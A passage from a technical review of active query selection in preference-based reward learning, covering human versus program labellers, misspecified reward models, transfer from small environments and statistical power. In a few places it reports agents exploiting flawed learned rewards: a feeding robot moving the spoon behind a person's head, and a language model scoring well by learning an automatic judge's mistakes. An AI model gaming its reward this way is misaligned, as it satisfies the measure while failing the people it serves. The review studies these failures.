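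An active method that scores higher on alignment with simulated users may therefore not produce better behaviour. People's preference for the behaviour learned with information gain is more direct evidence of better behaviour than the simulated learning curves are.

### People do not always answer as the model assumes

BALD can pick easy queries only if the system accurately models which queries people find easy. Bradley-Terry predicts that a large difference in reward always makes the choice easy. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) argues that people also give unreliable answers when two items have almost nothing in common, and builds this into its annotator model. A short, blunt summary and a long, careful one may be as hard to compare as two that are nearly the same.

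Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, recommend pairs with moderate reward differences when training reward models for language models. The mathematics of a simple case shows why. Suppose the reward is a single feature multiplied by an unknown weight. The information that a comparison gives about the weight is then proportional to

g² p(1 − p)

where g is the reward gap and p is the probability that the better clip wins. If g is close to zero, the answer is unpredictable but reveals almost nothing about the weight. If g is very large, the answer is predictable in advance. The maximum is at a gap of about 2.4, where the better clip wins 92% of the time. A rule that looks for a p of 0.5 would reject that pair.

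People may also judge clips by something other than total reward. Suppose one clip starts close to the goal and shows the agent dawdling, while another starts far away and shows it moving efficiently. The first can earn more reward, but a person might prefer the second because it has lower regret, meaning that it falls less short of the best possible behaviour. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested whether training people to judge by regret or by total reward would improve the learned rewards. Rewards learned from people trained to judge by regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from an untrained group. Training people to judge by total reward led to comparatively poor behaviour, even though the learning method assumed that they judged that way.

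### Labels from real people

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed comparison of human and synthetic labellers in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run, choosing queries by ensemble disagreement. Fifty people labelled each pair, and the majority answer became the label. The table shows the robot's return, averaged over ten runs, as a share of its return when trained on the true reward.

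| Stage of training | Labels from | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one round, same pairs for both | People | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| After one round, same pairs for both | Program | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| After the last round | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round | Program | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

People did better than the program at first but worse at the end. Their early advantage was probably because they called many pairs ties, which the program never did. This fits the earlier result on the four-legged robot, where an annotator that reported ties was more useful than one that always picked a winner.

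Metcalf and colleagues conclude that comparisons become harder for people as the robot improves. But people agreed with each other more as training went on, which would be surprising if they were increasingly guessing. They may instead have agreed on something the hand-written reward does not measure. For example, when people taught the robot to walk, it ended up running, with both feet off the ground at once.

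Metcalf and colleagues trained the reward model on the 100 pairs, out of 200 in the first round, on which people agreed most. The robot did worse at standing and walking than when the reward model was trained on a random 100, and about the same at running. Training on the 100 pairs with the least agreement gave the worst results on all three tasks. Avoiding difficult queries may therefore help, but choosing the easiest ones can waste labels on what the reward model could already predict.

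Unlike the work above, Zhou and Biyik compared active and random selection of queries, repeating their experiments with labels from crowd workers. Active selection did not beat random selection with any of the five uncertainty estimates, although BALD had clearly improved the ensemble when a program supplied the labels. No method predicted the human answers well. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the workers had different preferences, which one reward model cannot capture, but they did not test this.

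Human labels can also differ sharply from the reward that experimenters treat as true. In two datasets of a robot hand manipulating a pen, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that 60% and 55% of human labels contradicted that reward. The paper treats this as noise, but random guessing would produce only about 50% contradictions. In the 60% dataset, reversing every label would have matched the reward better, so people may have been judging consistently by a different standard. An active method tested on such data could learn what people want and still appear to fail when scored against the experimenters' reward.

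Active learning can keep its advantage over random selection when humans supply the labels. Zhao and Jun beat random selection on human judgements of language-model responses, but Gleave and Irving did not on human judgements of summaries. The two studies also used different reward models and selection rules, and these differences explain the different results at least as well as who supplied the labels.

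### Language models as annotators

Unlike human annotators, automatic judges don't get tired and can answer the same question many times, but their errors may be systematic. If a judge always prefers longer responses, collecting more labels from it will teach the reward model that preference more accurately. Disagreement between reward models won't reveal this bias, because all of them can learn it.

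Experiments with automatic judges can easily miss this. *ActiveDPO* (2025) tests its selection method for language models using a reward model trained on human labels in place of people. The reward model labels new responses during training, and the paper also proposes using its rewards to measure how well the language model has learned. Oh and colleagues also used the same judge for labelling and for measuring win rates. In both cases, a language model can score well by learning the judge's mistakes, as happened with Gemma-2B's empty responses.

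These experiments can show whether active selection helps a model learn a judge's preferences. They are much weaker evidence about learning from people, because a judge trained on many people's labels has already averaged out their disagreements and inconsistencies.

### When the reward model has the wrong form

A reward model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters can reproduce the person's preferences. This can harm active selection even when every answer is correct. Suppose someone wants a robot to move at 5 metres per second, but the reward model can represent only "faster is better" or "slower is better". If 80% of the pairs in the pool compare speeds below 5, a random sample leads to "faster is better", which is right for 80% of pairs. If an active rule draws 60% of its queries from speeds above 5, the result is "slower is better", which is right for only 20% of pairs. The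 learned reward therefore depends on which queries the system chose, whereas a correctly specified model would eventually learn the same reward from either sample.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested this and other broken assumptions with simulated people in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. Their motivating example was deciding which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each simulated person usually scored an option by a weighted sum of 3 to 15 features, with random weights between −1 and 1. The system asked each person for 5 to 50 comparisons and fitted a weighted sum to the answers. Keswani and colleagues then checked how many of 1,000 new comparisons the fitted sum predicted correctly, averaging over 50 simulated people.

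The study compared random selection with two active rules, BALD and one that picks the pair closest to the current decision boundary. Both active rules did better than random selection when the assumptions held. The table shows BALD's results when the assumptions did not hold.

| What differs from the assumptions | BALD compared with random selection |
|---|---|
| Random error after the person has scored the options | Still better, even with large errors |
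| Weights that vary from question to question | About the same for almost all noise levels |
| If-then rules instead of a weighted sum | Slightly better with many features, similar or worse with few |
| Features that affect each other's importance | Better after 30 comparisons if there are few such interactions |
| Features the system cannot see | Smaller advantage as more are missing |
| Preferences that change, with 5 features | Often better again within 10 to 20 comparisons |
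| Preferences that change after 20 or 30 comparisons, with 10 features | Often similar or worse for the remaining comparisons |

Misspecification usually eliminated BALD's advantage over random queries, but BALD did clearly worse mainly when preferences changed late. By then, the system had used its labels to refine weights that no longer matched the person's preferences. Random queries depended less on the old weights, so they remained more useful.

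Keswani and colleagues draw on a kidney-allocation study by Boestler and colleagues, in which people made 60 comparisons a day for ten days. Many participants gave the features noticeably different weights on different days. For some repeated questions, 10% to 18% of answers differed from the person's usual choice, and people were less consistent on questions they found difficult.

BALD tolerates one kind of noise but not the other partly because the simulated people had different amounts of noise. If features are spread evenly from 1 to 10, as the set-up suggests, a noise setting of 1 shifts the difference between two options by about 1 unit when it affects the final answer, but by about 4 units when it affects the weights.

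These simulated people are all simple, and the reward model is a weighted sum. A neural network can represent if-then rules and interactions, so some of these failures may not carry over to it. But it cannot recover features that are missing from its input, and it is just as vulnerable to changing preferences.

### High accuracy and poor behaviour

A flexible reward model has a different weakness, because it can fit the same answers in many ways. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on three simulated robot tasks. They recorded 324 attempts by agents of varying skill and had a program label every possible pair, which gave 52,326 preferences. The learning was therefore passive, with no selection of queries. They then trained agents on the learned rewards and, for comparison, on the true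 ones.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards were higher for the bad behaviour than for expert behaviour, so the agents had done what they were rewarded for. In the feeding task, nearly all recordings showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give more reward for moving further in that direction, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. This mistake barely affects accuracy on new pairs, since these come from the same kind of recordings.

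Three factors made such mistakes worse. The first was distractor features, inputs that have no effect on the true reward but happen to correlate with it. In the reaching task, fast-moving arms had slightly higher rewards in the recordings, and the trained robot folded its arm and spun. Removing the distractors greatly improved its behaviour. Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, where the misleading feature was the distance to the mouth, which the reward model needed.

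The second was noise in the labels. A simulated annotator that followed the Bradley-Terry model mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, and the reward model stayed accurate, but the resulting behaviour was much worse. More labels did not solve the problem, and in one comparison they made it worse. The third was missing information. When the reward model's input left out the food's location, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. An agent trained on the true reward with the same limited input succeeded 99% of the time.

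This failure would probably not have shown up in standard running tasks. In HalfCheetah, where the reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward no longer scored the wrong behaviour higher once the reward model was trained on at least 7,140 preferences. Many comparisons of active and random selection use tasks like HalfCheetah.

Tien and colleagues also tried collecting new labels during training. In each of 50 rounds, they compared 10 recordings of the latest agent with each other and with the original recordings. The reward models remained accurate, but the agents still behaved poorly. On-policy queries were not enough here, although they had helped Hu and colleagues a lot with walking robots. The experiment does not show how a selection rule based on uncertainty would have performed, because the queries covered every available pair.

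### Can active selection correct a misleading reward?

In principle, BALD can expose a misleading feature. Suppose a robot in the recordings stands still only at the goal. Two members of a four-member ensemble reward it for reaching the goal, and the other two reward it for standing still. All four agree on the recordings but disagree sharply on a clip of the robot standing still somewhere else, so BALD would select that clip. This works only if the pool contains such a clip and at least one member has learned the right explanation. If all four reward standing still, the clip gets a low score.

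Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested this in six gridworld tasks with built-in misleading features. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops, so still water predicts that the agent has reached the goal. In others, the goal is nearly always in one place during training but can be elsewhere in the test, or the key the agent must fetch is usually yellow.

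Their own method, IMPEC, uses information gain to pick one clip at a time, then compares that clip with earlier ones until it finds the clip's place in a ranked list. The ranking supplies labels for pairs that nobody compared, so sorting 30 clips takes about 108 comparisons at best but labels all 435 pairs. This uses the links between comparisons that Clarke had noted and that ordinary acquisition functions ignore. The table shows the average return over five runs, with 300 or 600 labels per run.

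| Task | Random selection | Information gain | Volume removal | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty grid | 12.9 | 7.3 | 14.7 | 18.1 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.2 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 11.8 |
| Lava | 8.7 | 13.3 | 9.8 | 17.7 |
| Lava, goal moved in the test | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Fetching a key | 10.6 | 9.9 | 10.8 | 11.5 |
| Going to a door | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Ordinary active selection showed no reliable advantage. Information gain had a higher average return than random selection in two tasks and a lower one in four, though the gap in the door task is too small to show in the table. None of these differences was statistically significant. IMPEC did better in most tasks, but only one of its six gains was significant at the usual 5% level.

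A separate test with 25 runs per version helps to explain why. Random selection and information gain without the ranked list each failed in 6 runs. IMPEC failed in 2, or in 4 when it picked clips at random. The ranking and the active choice of clips may both help, but differences of two to four failures could easily be due to chance. Random selection became as consistent as IMPEC when Chen and colleagues gave it 1,500 labels, five times as many as IMPEC used.

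The ranked list may work poorly with human answers. Chen and colleagues kept the noise in their labels low and warn that IMPEC could be sensitive to noise. Placing a clip in a list of 30 by repeated halving takes about five comparisons. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in five is 41%. An error in the first comparison can put the clip in the wrong half of the list and produce as many as 15 wrong labels.

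## How can transfer be tested before a method is trusted?

Comparing active and random selection on a new task would take more labels than active selection could save, so a team has to judge from experiments on other tasks, usually smaller ones. Small experiments have reproduced some broad conclusions from large ones, but they have also missed details that mattered and, in at least one case, shown no sign of a failure that occurred at larger scale.

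### Small environments as guides to Atari

The most direct check comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, without preferences. Rainbow is an agent that adds six improvements to DQN, and its developers tested it on 57 Atari games. In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) estimated that those tests took about 34,200 GPU hours and asked whether experiments requiring much less computation would have led to the same conclusions. They added each improvement to DQN and removed each one from Rainbow in four small environments, including CartPole and Acrobot, with 100 runs per version. They then repeated this with 10 runs per version in MinAtar, a set of five Atari games simplified to a 10-by-10 grid.

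The main conclusion held up, since combining all the improvements again gave the best agent overall. But predicting the whole range of possible returns instead of only the average, which had helped on Atari, was less reliable in the smaller environments. Adding this feature to DQN sometimes made it worse, and removing it from Rainbow sometimes made it better. Someone who had seen only the small experiments might have dropped a feature that helps on Atari.

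Obando-Ceron and Castro also used Atari to test a new finding from the small environments. DQN usually trains with the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors, but in every small environment it learned much better with squared error. On 60 Atari games, squared error with Adam, the optimiser from the small experiments, clearly beat the original pairing of the Huber loss with RMSProp, an older optimiser. With RMSProp, however, the Huber loss tended to do better than squared error. The finding therefore depended on the optimiser, which had stayed fixed throughout the small experiments.

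Tuning can also change which method looks best. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, describe how a method called SiMPLe outperformed Rainbow when agents could take only 100,000 actions per game. Other researchers then retuned Rainbow for these short runs, without changing the algorithm, and it outperformed SiMPLe. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, found the same problem on a much larger scale, using 114 datasets of recorded behaviour and no active selection. Careful tuning often changed the ranking of methods, and so did the choice of datasets, even when as many were used as in a standard benchmark.

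*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) argues that moving an algorithm to a new environment requires understanding how sensitive it is to its settings and to the environment's properties. The same argument applies to selection rules. Knowing that a rule worked "on Atari" or "in a gridworld" provides little of that information.

### When a different model uses the data

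Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested whether the gains from active selection carry over between datasets and models. They trained three kinds of text classifier on four datasets, averaging over ten runs, and compared random selection with three active rules, which were entropy, disagreement within a committee of models, and a version of BALD. At least one active rule beat random selection in 75% of the combinations of classifier, dataset and number of labels.

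This result is weaker than it sounds. If every rule were equally good, random selection would come first a quarter of the time against three active rules and a third of the time against two, which is how many Lowell and colleagues tried with one of the classifiers. At least one active rule would then beat random selection in about 72% of combinations, close to the share they observed.

In practice, a team has to choose one rule in advance. Individually, the active rules beat random selection in 39 of 64 comparisons (60.9%). Sixteen of those wins came from one dataset, where the task is to separate subjective sentences from objective ones. On the other three datasets, the active rules won 23 of 48 comparisons.

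The results were worse when one classifier chose the data and a different one learned from it. Active selection then beat random selection in only 37.5% of comparisons. On product reviews, for example, one type of network reached 74.1% accuracy with random data, 74.8% with data it had selected and 71.5% with data selected by another type of network. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) discusses this as the "test of time" problem, because labelled data often stays in use longer than the model that selected it. Preference data has the same problem if developers later use it to train a larger reward model.

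Other evidence is more favourable. In Lowell and colleagues' experiments on recognising names in text, active selection helped consistently, even after a change of model. *An Expanded Benchmark that Rediscovers and Affirms the Edge of Uncertainty Sampling* (2023) reports that picking uncertain examples remained competitive on most of its tabular datasets, though it worked less well when one model selected the examples and a different one learned from them. But *Towards Comparable Active Learning* (2023) cites a review of published results in which every active method studied gave significant gains only in the paper that introduced it. A gain in a method's original paper is therefore weak evidence about other tasks.

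### Very small tasks for finding faults

A failure in a complex environment can have many possible causes. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces simple diagnostic tasks to separate them, much as unit tests check one part of a program at a time. Each task is designed to test a single ability as simply as possible, and the whole set is designed to cover many abilities. Clarke's Repeated CartPole is the same kind of diagnostic, for redundant queries.

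One of the *DERAIL* tasks, Branching, tests exploration. The agent must choose correctly between two actions ten times in a row, and any mistake leads to a dead end with no reward. An agent acting at random reaches the goal about once in 1,024 attempts. Over 15 runs, an implementation of Christiano and colleagues' method did worse on Branching than methods that learn from demonstrations.

Freire and colleagues suspect a vicious circle. If the agent stumbles on a good state it has never seen, the reward model's prediction for that state is arbitrary, and probably lower than its prediction for a familiar, fairly good state. Training therefore steers the agent away from the new state, so the annotator sees no more clips of it.

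All three remedies tested raised the return on Branching: slowing down the policy's learning, making 10% of the agent's actions random when collecting clips, and rewarding behaviour that had rarely appeared in queries. The random actions gave the most stable results and matched or beat the original method on every task. The bonus for rare behaviour did badly on two tasks with many possible states, probably because the agent explored too much.

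*DERAIL* does not test these remedies in complex environments. PEBBLE and RUNE later improved results on simulated robots by encouraging exploration, which suggests that the general diagnosis carries over. However, both used different bonuses from those in *DERAIL*, so their results do not show that these particular remedies carry over.

The experiment itself was flawed on two other tasks. Every comparison was a tie, as with CartPole's standard reward, so the reward model learned nothing. Some runs still reached expert performance because the reward model's random starting weights happened to favour the right behaviour. Clarke lost a week of Acrobot experiments to the same kind of luck, which a quick run with an untrained reward model would have revealed.

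### A failure that a gridworld hid

A learned reward can train one agent well and still fail to train another. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They first trained a reward model alongside an agent, the sampler, whose behaviour supplied the clips. They then froze the reward model, used it to train a new agent, the relearner, from scratch, and scored both agents on the true reward.

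In HalfCheetah, the sampler trained for between 1 million and 8 million steps in total, always with 2,000 randomly chosen comparisons. More training improved the sampler but made the relearner worse. Each amount of training had ten runs of reward learning, and five relearners trained on each learned reward.

This may be because a sampler with more training spent most of its time behaving well, so few of the compared clips showed poor behaviour or the steps between poor and good. The reward model therefore had little information about how a new agent, which starts out behaving badly, should improve.

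McKinney and colleagues did not see this effect in a 10-by-10 gridworld. They suggest that an agent there either finds the best policy for the learned reward or fails to explore at all, so partial failure is unlikely. A researcher who tested only in the gridworld would have concluded that extra training was harmless.

Clarke trained a new agent in every round, so the CartPole and gridworld results measure something close to the performance of a relearner, an agent trained from scratch on the learned reward. Most of the robotics studies, including PEBBLE, report the performance of the sampler, the agent trained while the reward was being learned. A selection rule could therefore appear to fail in CartPole and succeed on a robot simply because the experiments measured different things.

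It also complicates the case for on-policy queries. These queries helped Hu and colleagues train walking robots, but they may concentrate labels on good behaviour and leave a new agent without guidance. McKinney and colleagues chose queries at random, so they did not test whether active selection reduces or worsens this problem.

### A test procedure

The procedure below combines these studies with the earlier findings on active reward learning, but it is not an established protocol. It tests whether the cause of a success or failure transfers, because a tie or a win in one environment is weak evidence of how a method will perform in the next.

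1. Run a small pilot on the target task with random queries, and measure the properties that could affect active selection.
2. Use the measurements to predict whether active selection will help and by roughly how much, and write the prediction down.
3. Change one property at a time in a small environment, and check whether the results change as predicted.
4. Repeat the most important tests in an environment of middling complexity, and compare the results with the prediction.

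The pilot labels are not wasted, since they can also train the first reward model. The table shows what to measure.

| Property | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Labels needed under random selection | Fit reward models to larger and larger random samples of the labels | Improvement stops after a few dozen labels |
| Share of informative pairs | Count labels that a reward model fitted to the other labels fails to predict | Almost none, or so many that random selection finds plenty |
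| Redundancy | Label the highest-scoring pair, update the model and rescore the rest | The other high scores collapse |
| Calibration | Check whether the most uncertain predictions are also the most often wrong | Little or no correlation |
| On-policy share | Count how many selected clips come from the agent's latest episodes | Far fewer than in a random sample of recent behaviour |
| Annotator error | Repeat some random queries and some actively selected ones | More contradictions on the selected queries |

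Repeating queries gives an estimate of the annotator's error rate. If an annotator makes independent errors with probability ε, two answers to the same query contradict each other with probability 2ε(1 − ε). Contradictions on 18% of repeated queries imply an error rate of 10%, and contradictions on 32% imply 20%. The estimate misses any mistake that the annotator makes consistently, and it will be too low if the annotator remembers the first answer.

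A pilot gives a poor estimate of how common very rare behaviour is. If none of 200 random pairs is informative, the true share could still be as high as 1.5%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. At that share, a pool of 50 pairs would contain an informative one about half the time. But the share could also be 0.01%, and the pool would almost never contain one. Active selection might help in the first case but would be useless in the second, and the pilot cannot distinguish them.

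Early results can also mislead. In one comparison by Lowell and colleagues, where the task was to classify questions by topic, active selection was 1.4 percentage points behind random selection after 10% of the data was labelled, but 1.8 points ahead after 20%. This is another reason to measure causes in the pilot rather than only check which rule is ahead.

### From measurements to a prediction

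Suppose a pilot suggests that random selection needs 400 labels, and that the uncertainty estimates start to predict errors after about 100. Suppose also that, in simulations with a perfect annotator, each actively selected label after that point is worth three random ones. The rough formula for a cold start then predicts a saving of

(1 − 100/400) × (1 − 1/3) = 50%

Now suppose that the annotator gets 10% of random queries wrong and 20% of the selected ones. A label then conveys at most 0.53 bits on a random query and 0.28 bits on a selected one, so each selected label is worth only about 1.57 random ones. The predicted saving drops to

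(1 − 100/400) × (1 − 1/1.57) = 27%

These figures are too rough to trust to within a few percentage points, but they are useful for showing which measurement matters most. Here, halving the annotator's extra errors would probably help more than looking for a better acquisition function.

### Changing one property at a time

Clarke's lava gridworld changed three things at once, so its results can't show which change let active selection win. Rarity is easier to isolate in Branching, because the path length can be adjusted. The table is based on the assumptions that each clip is a whole attempt by an agent acting at random and that the pool holds 50 pairs.

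| Correct choices needed | Attempts that reach the goal | Chance that the pool contains one | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 99.8% | Little gain, because random queries also find the goal |
| 7 | 1 in 128 | 54% | A clear gain, especially with a larger pool |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 9% | No gain unless the pool grows to about 1,500 pairs |

This would test all three cases of Clarke's rule, including the one that no toy experiment has produced. A longer path also has more states, so the experimenter should keep the size of the reward model's input fixed and check separately how many labels the model needs to learn the reward. Similar experiments could add copies of clips to the pool, raise the annotator's error rate, or mix in old behaviour.

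A moderately complex experiment, such as one in MinAtar or HalfCheetah, can catch effects that appear only with larger networks or richer behaviour. Obando-Ceron and Castro found that one variant of Rainbow did worse than the original in the four small environments but tended to do better in MinAtar. McKinney and colleagues needed HalfCheetah to see that extra training harmed the relearner.

The team should make the same change in Branching and in MinAtar. If making informative clips rarer removes active selection's advantage in both, and a larger pool restores it in both, the team has good reason to expect the same in the target environment. If the prediction fails in MinAtar, the team has no sound basis for applying it to a more complex environment, and random selection is the safer choice.

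Obando-Ceron and colleagues propose a score for how consistently settings rank across environments, which could also be applied to selection rules. The gap between each rule's best and worst rank is divided by one less than the number of rules, and the results are averaged. A score of 0 means the ranking is the same in every environment. Suppose BALD, disagreement and random selection rank first, second and third in one environment, and third, second and first in another. Their gaps are 2, 0 and 2, so the score is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67.

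The score can mislead when there are few runs. It treats rules as tied when their results overlap, so if noise makes all the results overlap, every rule gets the same rank in every environment. The score is then 0, which looks like perfect transfer even though the experiment was too small to distinguish the rules.

### How many runs are enough?

Reinforcement learning results vary so much that two groups of runs can differ significantly even when they use the same algorithm. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) found such a difference between two groups of five runs on HalfCheetah (p = 0.031).

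Colas and colleagues recommend working out the number of runs in advance. When both selection rules vary by the same amount, a standard approximation is

runs per rule = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × (σ/δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. For a test at the 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ, z₂ is 0.84.

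Suppose the number of labels needed has a standard deviation of 50% of its mean, and the team wants to detect a 20% difference. Then

runs per rule = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5/0.2)² = 98

Many experiments on active reward learning have used 3 to 20 runs. The next table shows what experiments of that size could detect with the same amount of variation.

| Runs per rule | Difference detectable with 80% power | Chance of detecting a 20% difference |
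|---|---|---|
| 3 | 114% | 8% |
| 5 | 89% | 10% |
| 10 | 63% | 15% |
| 20 | 44% | 24% |
| 40 | 31% | 43% |
| 98 | 20% | 80% |

With three runs, a saving would have to exceed 100% of the labels to be detected reliably, which is impossible. Even with 20 runs, a real 20% saving would look like a tie about three times in four. A tie in an experiment of this size is therefore weak evidence that active selection doesn't help.

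Small experiments also exaggerate the differences they detect. With five runs per rule, an observed difference must be at least 62% to be significant. If the true saving is 20%, any significant result in the right direction overstates it at least threefold.

The 50% figure is an illustration, and each team has to estimate the variation in its own environment. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, because smaller pilots tend to underestimate the variation. In one of their examples, a comparison needed 17 runs, but an unlucky five-run pilot could have led to an estimate of 7. Testing several rules requires more runs. With the 50% figure, comparing four acquisition functions with random selection would take about 139 runs per rule to keep the overall risk of a false positive at about 5%.

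Pairing the runs can reduce the number needed. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes running both methods with the same random seeds and calculating the number of pairs from how much the difference between their results varies. If paired results have a correlation of 0.5, 49 pairs are enough, compared with 98 separate runs of each rule. The benefit may be smaller in reward learning, because the two agents start to behave differently as soon as they learn from different queries.

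The number of runs needed also varies between environments. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, ran four algorithms 250 times at each setting and simulated smaller studies by sampling from the results. With three runs, the simulated studies ranked the algorithms wrongly 7% of the time in CartPole and 47% of the time in Acrobot. With 30 runs, these error rates fell to 0% and 22%. *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* (2024) shows that averaging only three or five runs could also place an active selection rule below random selection when its true average was higher.

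Averages can also hide complete failures. In one of Patterson and colleagues' tests of DQN on CartPole, about 70% of runs ended with a return near 20 and 30% with a return near 250. An experiment with only three such runs would have nothing but failures about a third of the time. When an experiment counts the labels needed to solve a task, the researchers should report how many runs never solved it instead of leaving those runs out.

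A full comparison on the target task is rarely practical. Detecting the 27% saving predicted above would take about 54 runs per rule, roughly 37,000 labels in total, whereas using random selection without a comparison would take 400. Large experiments therefore have to be run on tasks where a program can supply the labels.

### A fair baseline

The baseline should be random selection with everything else unchanged, including the ensemble, the source of the clips, the retraining schedule and how often the agent is tested. In a gridworld where the agent earned rewards for staying in one room, McKinney and colleagues compared a single reward model with an ensemble of five. The samplers did about equally well, but some relearners trained on the single model did far worse than their samplers, while those trained on the ensemble always did at least as well as theirs. An experimenter who used the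 ensemble only with active selection would mistake this improvement for an effect of active selection.

Researchers also need to tune both rules equally. If they try 50 settings for BALD and leave random selection on its defaults, the comparison partly measures tuning effort. Patterson and colleagues recommend choosing the one setting for each algorithm that works best across all the environments, then running the algorithm many more times with that setting. In their experiments, DQN looked reliable when they tuned it for each environment separately, but with one shared setting it did worse than an agent acting at random in two of the six environments.

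Using the same settings across tasks is especially appropriate for active selection, because retuning an acquisition function on a new task takes labels, which offset the labels it saves.

Equal computation is harder to define, since active selection has to score a pool and random selection does not. One solution is to give both rules the same total budget, so that the money saved on computation under random selection goes to extra labels.

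Three further controls show whether the experiment can distinguish good reward models from bad ones: an agent that acts at random, an agent trained on an untrained reward model, and an agent trained on the true reward. Clarke used all three in the first CartPole comparison. If the agent with the untrained reward model solves the task, the environment is unsuitable. If the agent with the true reward fails, the problem lies in the reinforcement learning algorithm, and no choice of queries will fix it.

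### Measuring behaviour

The main measure should be how well the agent performs on the true objective. The reward model's accuracy on new comparisons can help explain why a method failed, but high accuracy doesn't guarantee good behavior. In the experiments with robots that learned from misleading rewards, a reward model with over 90% accuracy still trained an agent that almost never succeeded.

An experimenter should test both the agent that trained alongside the reward model and a new agent trained from scratch on the finished reward model. Testing the first agent is enough if the team will keep that agent and discard the reward model. If the team plans to reuse the reward model, perhaps with a stronger algorithm, it needs to test the new agent too.

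Changing the environment slightly before the final test also helps. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward model trained on the true rewards that an expert collected in a gridworld. The model had fitted that environment without learning the task, so in a modified version with two goals, its rewards were very different from the true ones and close to zero for reaching a goal.

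### Tasks without a true reward

For many of the most important tasks, such as giving good advice, nobody can write down a true reward. But people can compare the final behaviour of two agents. Ideally, they don't know which agent is which and didn't supply any of the training labels. Detecting that they prefer one agent 55% of the time instead of 50% takes about 780 comparisons. This only shows which of those two agents is better, so comparing the selection rules would require training several agents with each rule.

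Like an automatic judge's verdicts, these judgements can share the faults of the training labels, so an active method may win the final comparison by learning those faults faster. The procedure can show that active selection learns people's answers with fewer labels, but not that those answers reflect what people would want if they knew more.

A test with human annotators cannot always identify the cause of a failure. If active selection does worse than predicted, the selection rule may have chosen badly, the reward model may be unable to represent what people want, or people may have changed their minds. With a known reward, an experimenter can remove these possibilities one at a time. Gleave and Irving's stand-in for human annotators also allows this, but it omits anything the original labels missed.

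A team that uses the method anyway can choose some queries at random. These give a representative sample for checking the reward model, and they depend less on the model that selected the rest. In the worked example, a selected label is worth 1.57 random ones once the uncertainty estimates are useful, so making a fifth of the queries random would lower the average value of a label by only about 7%.
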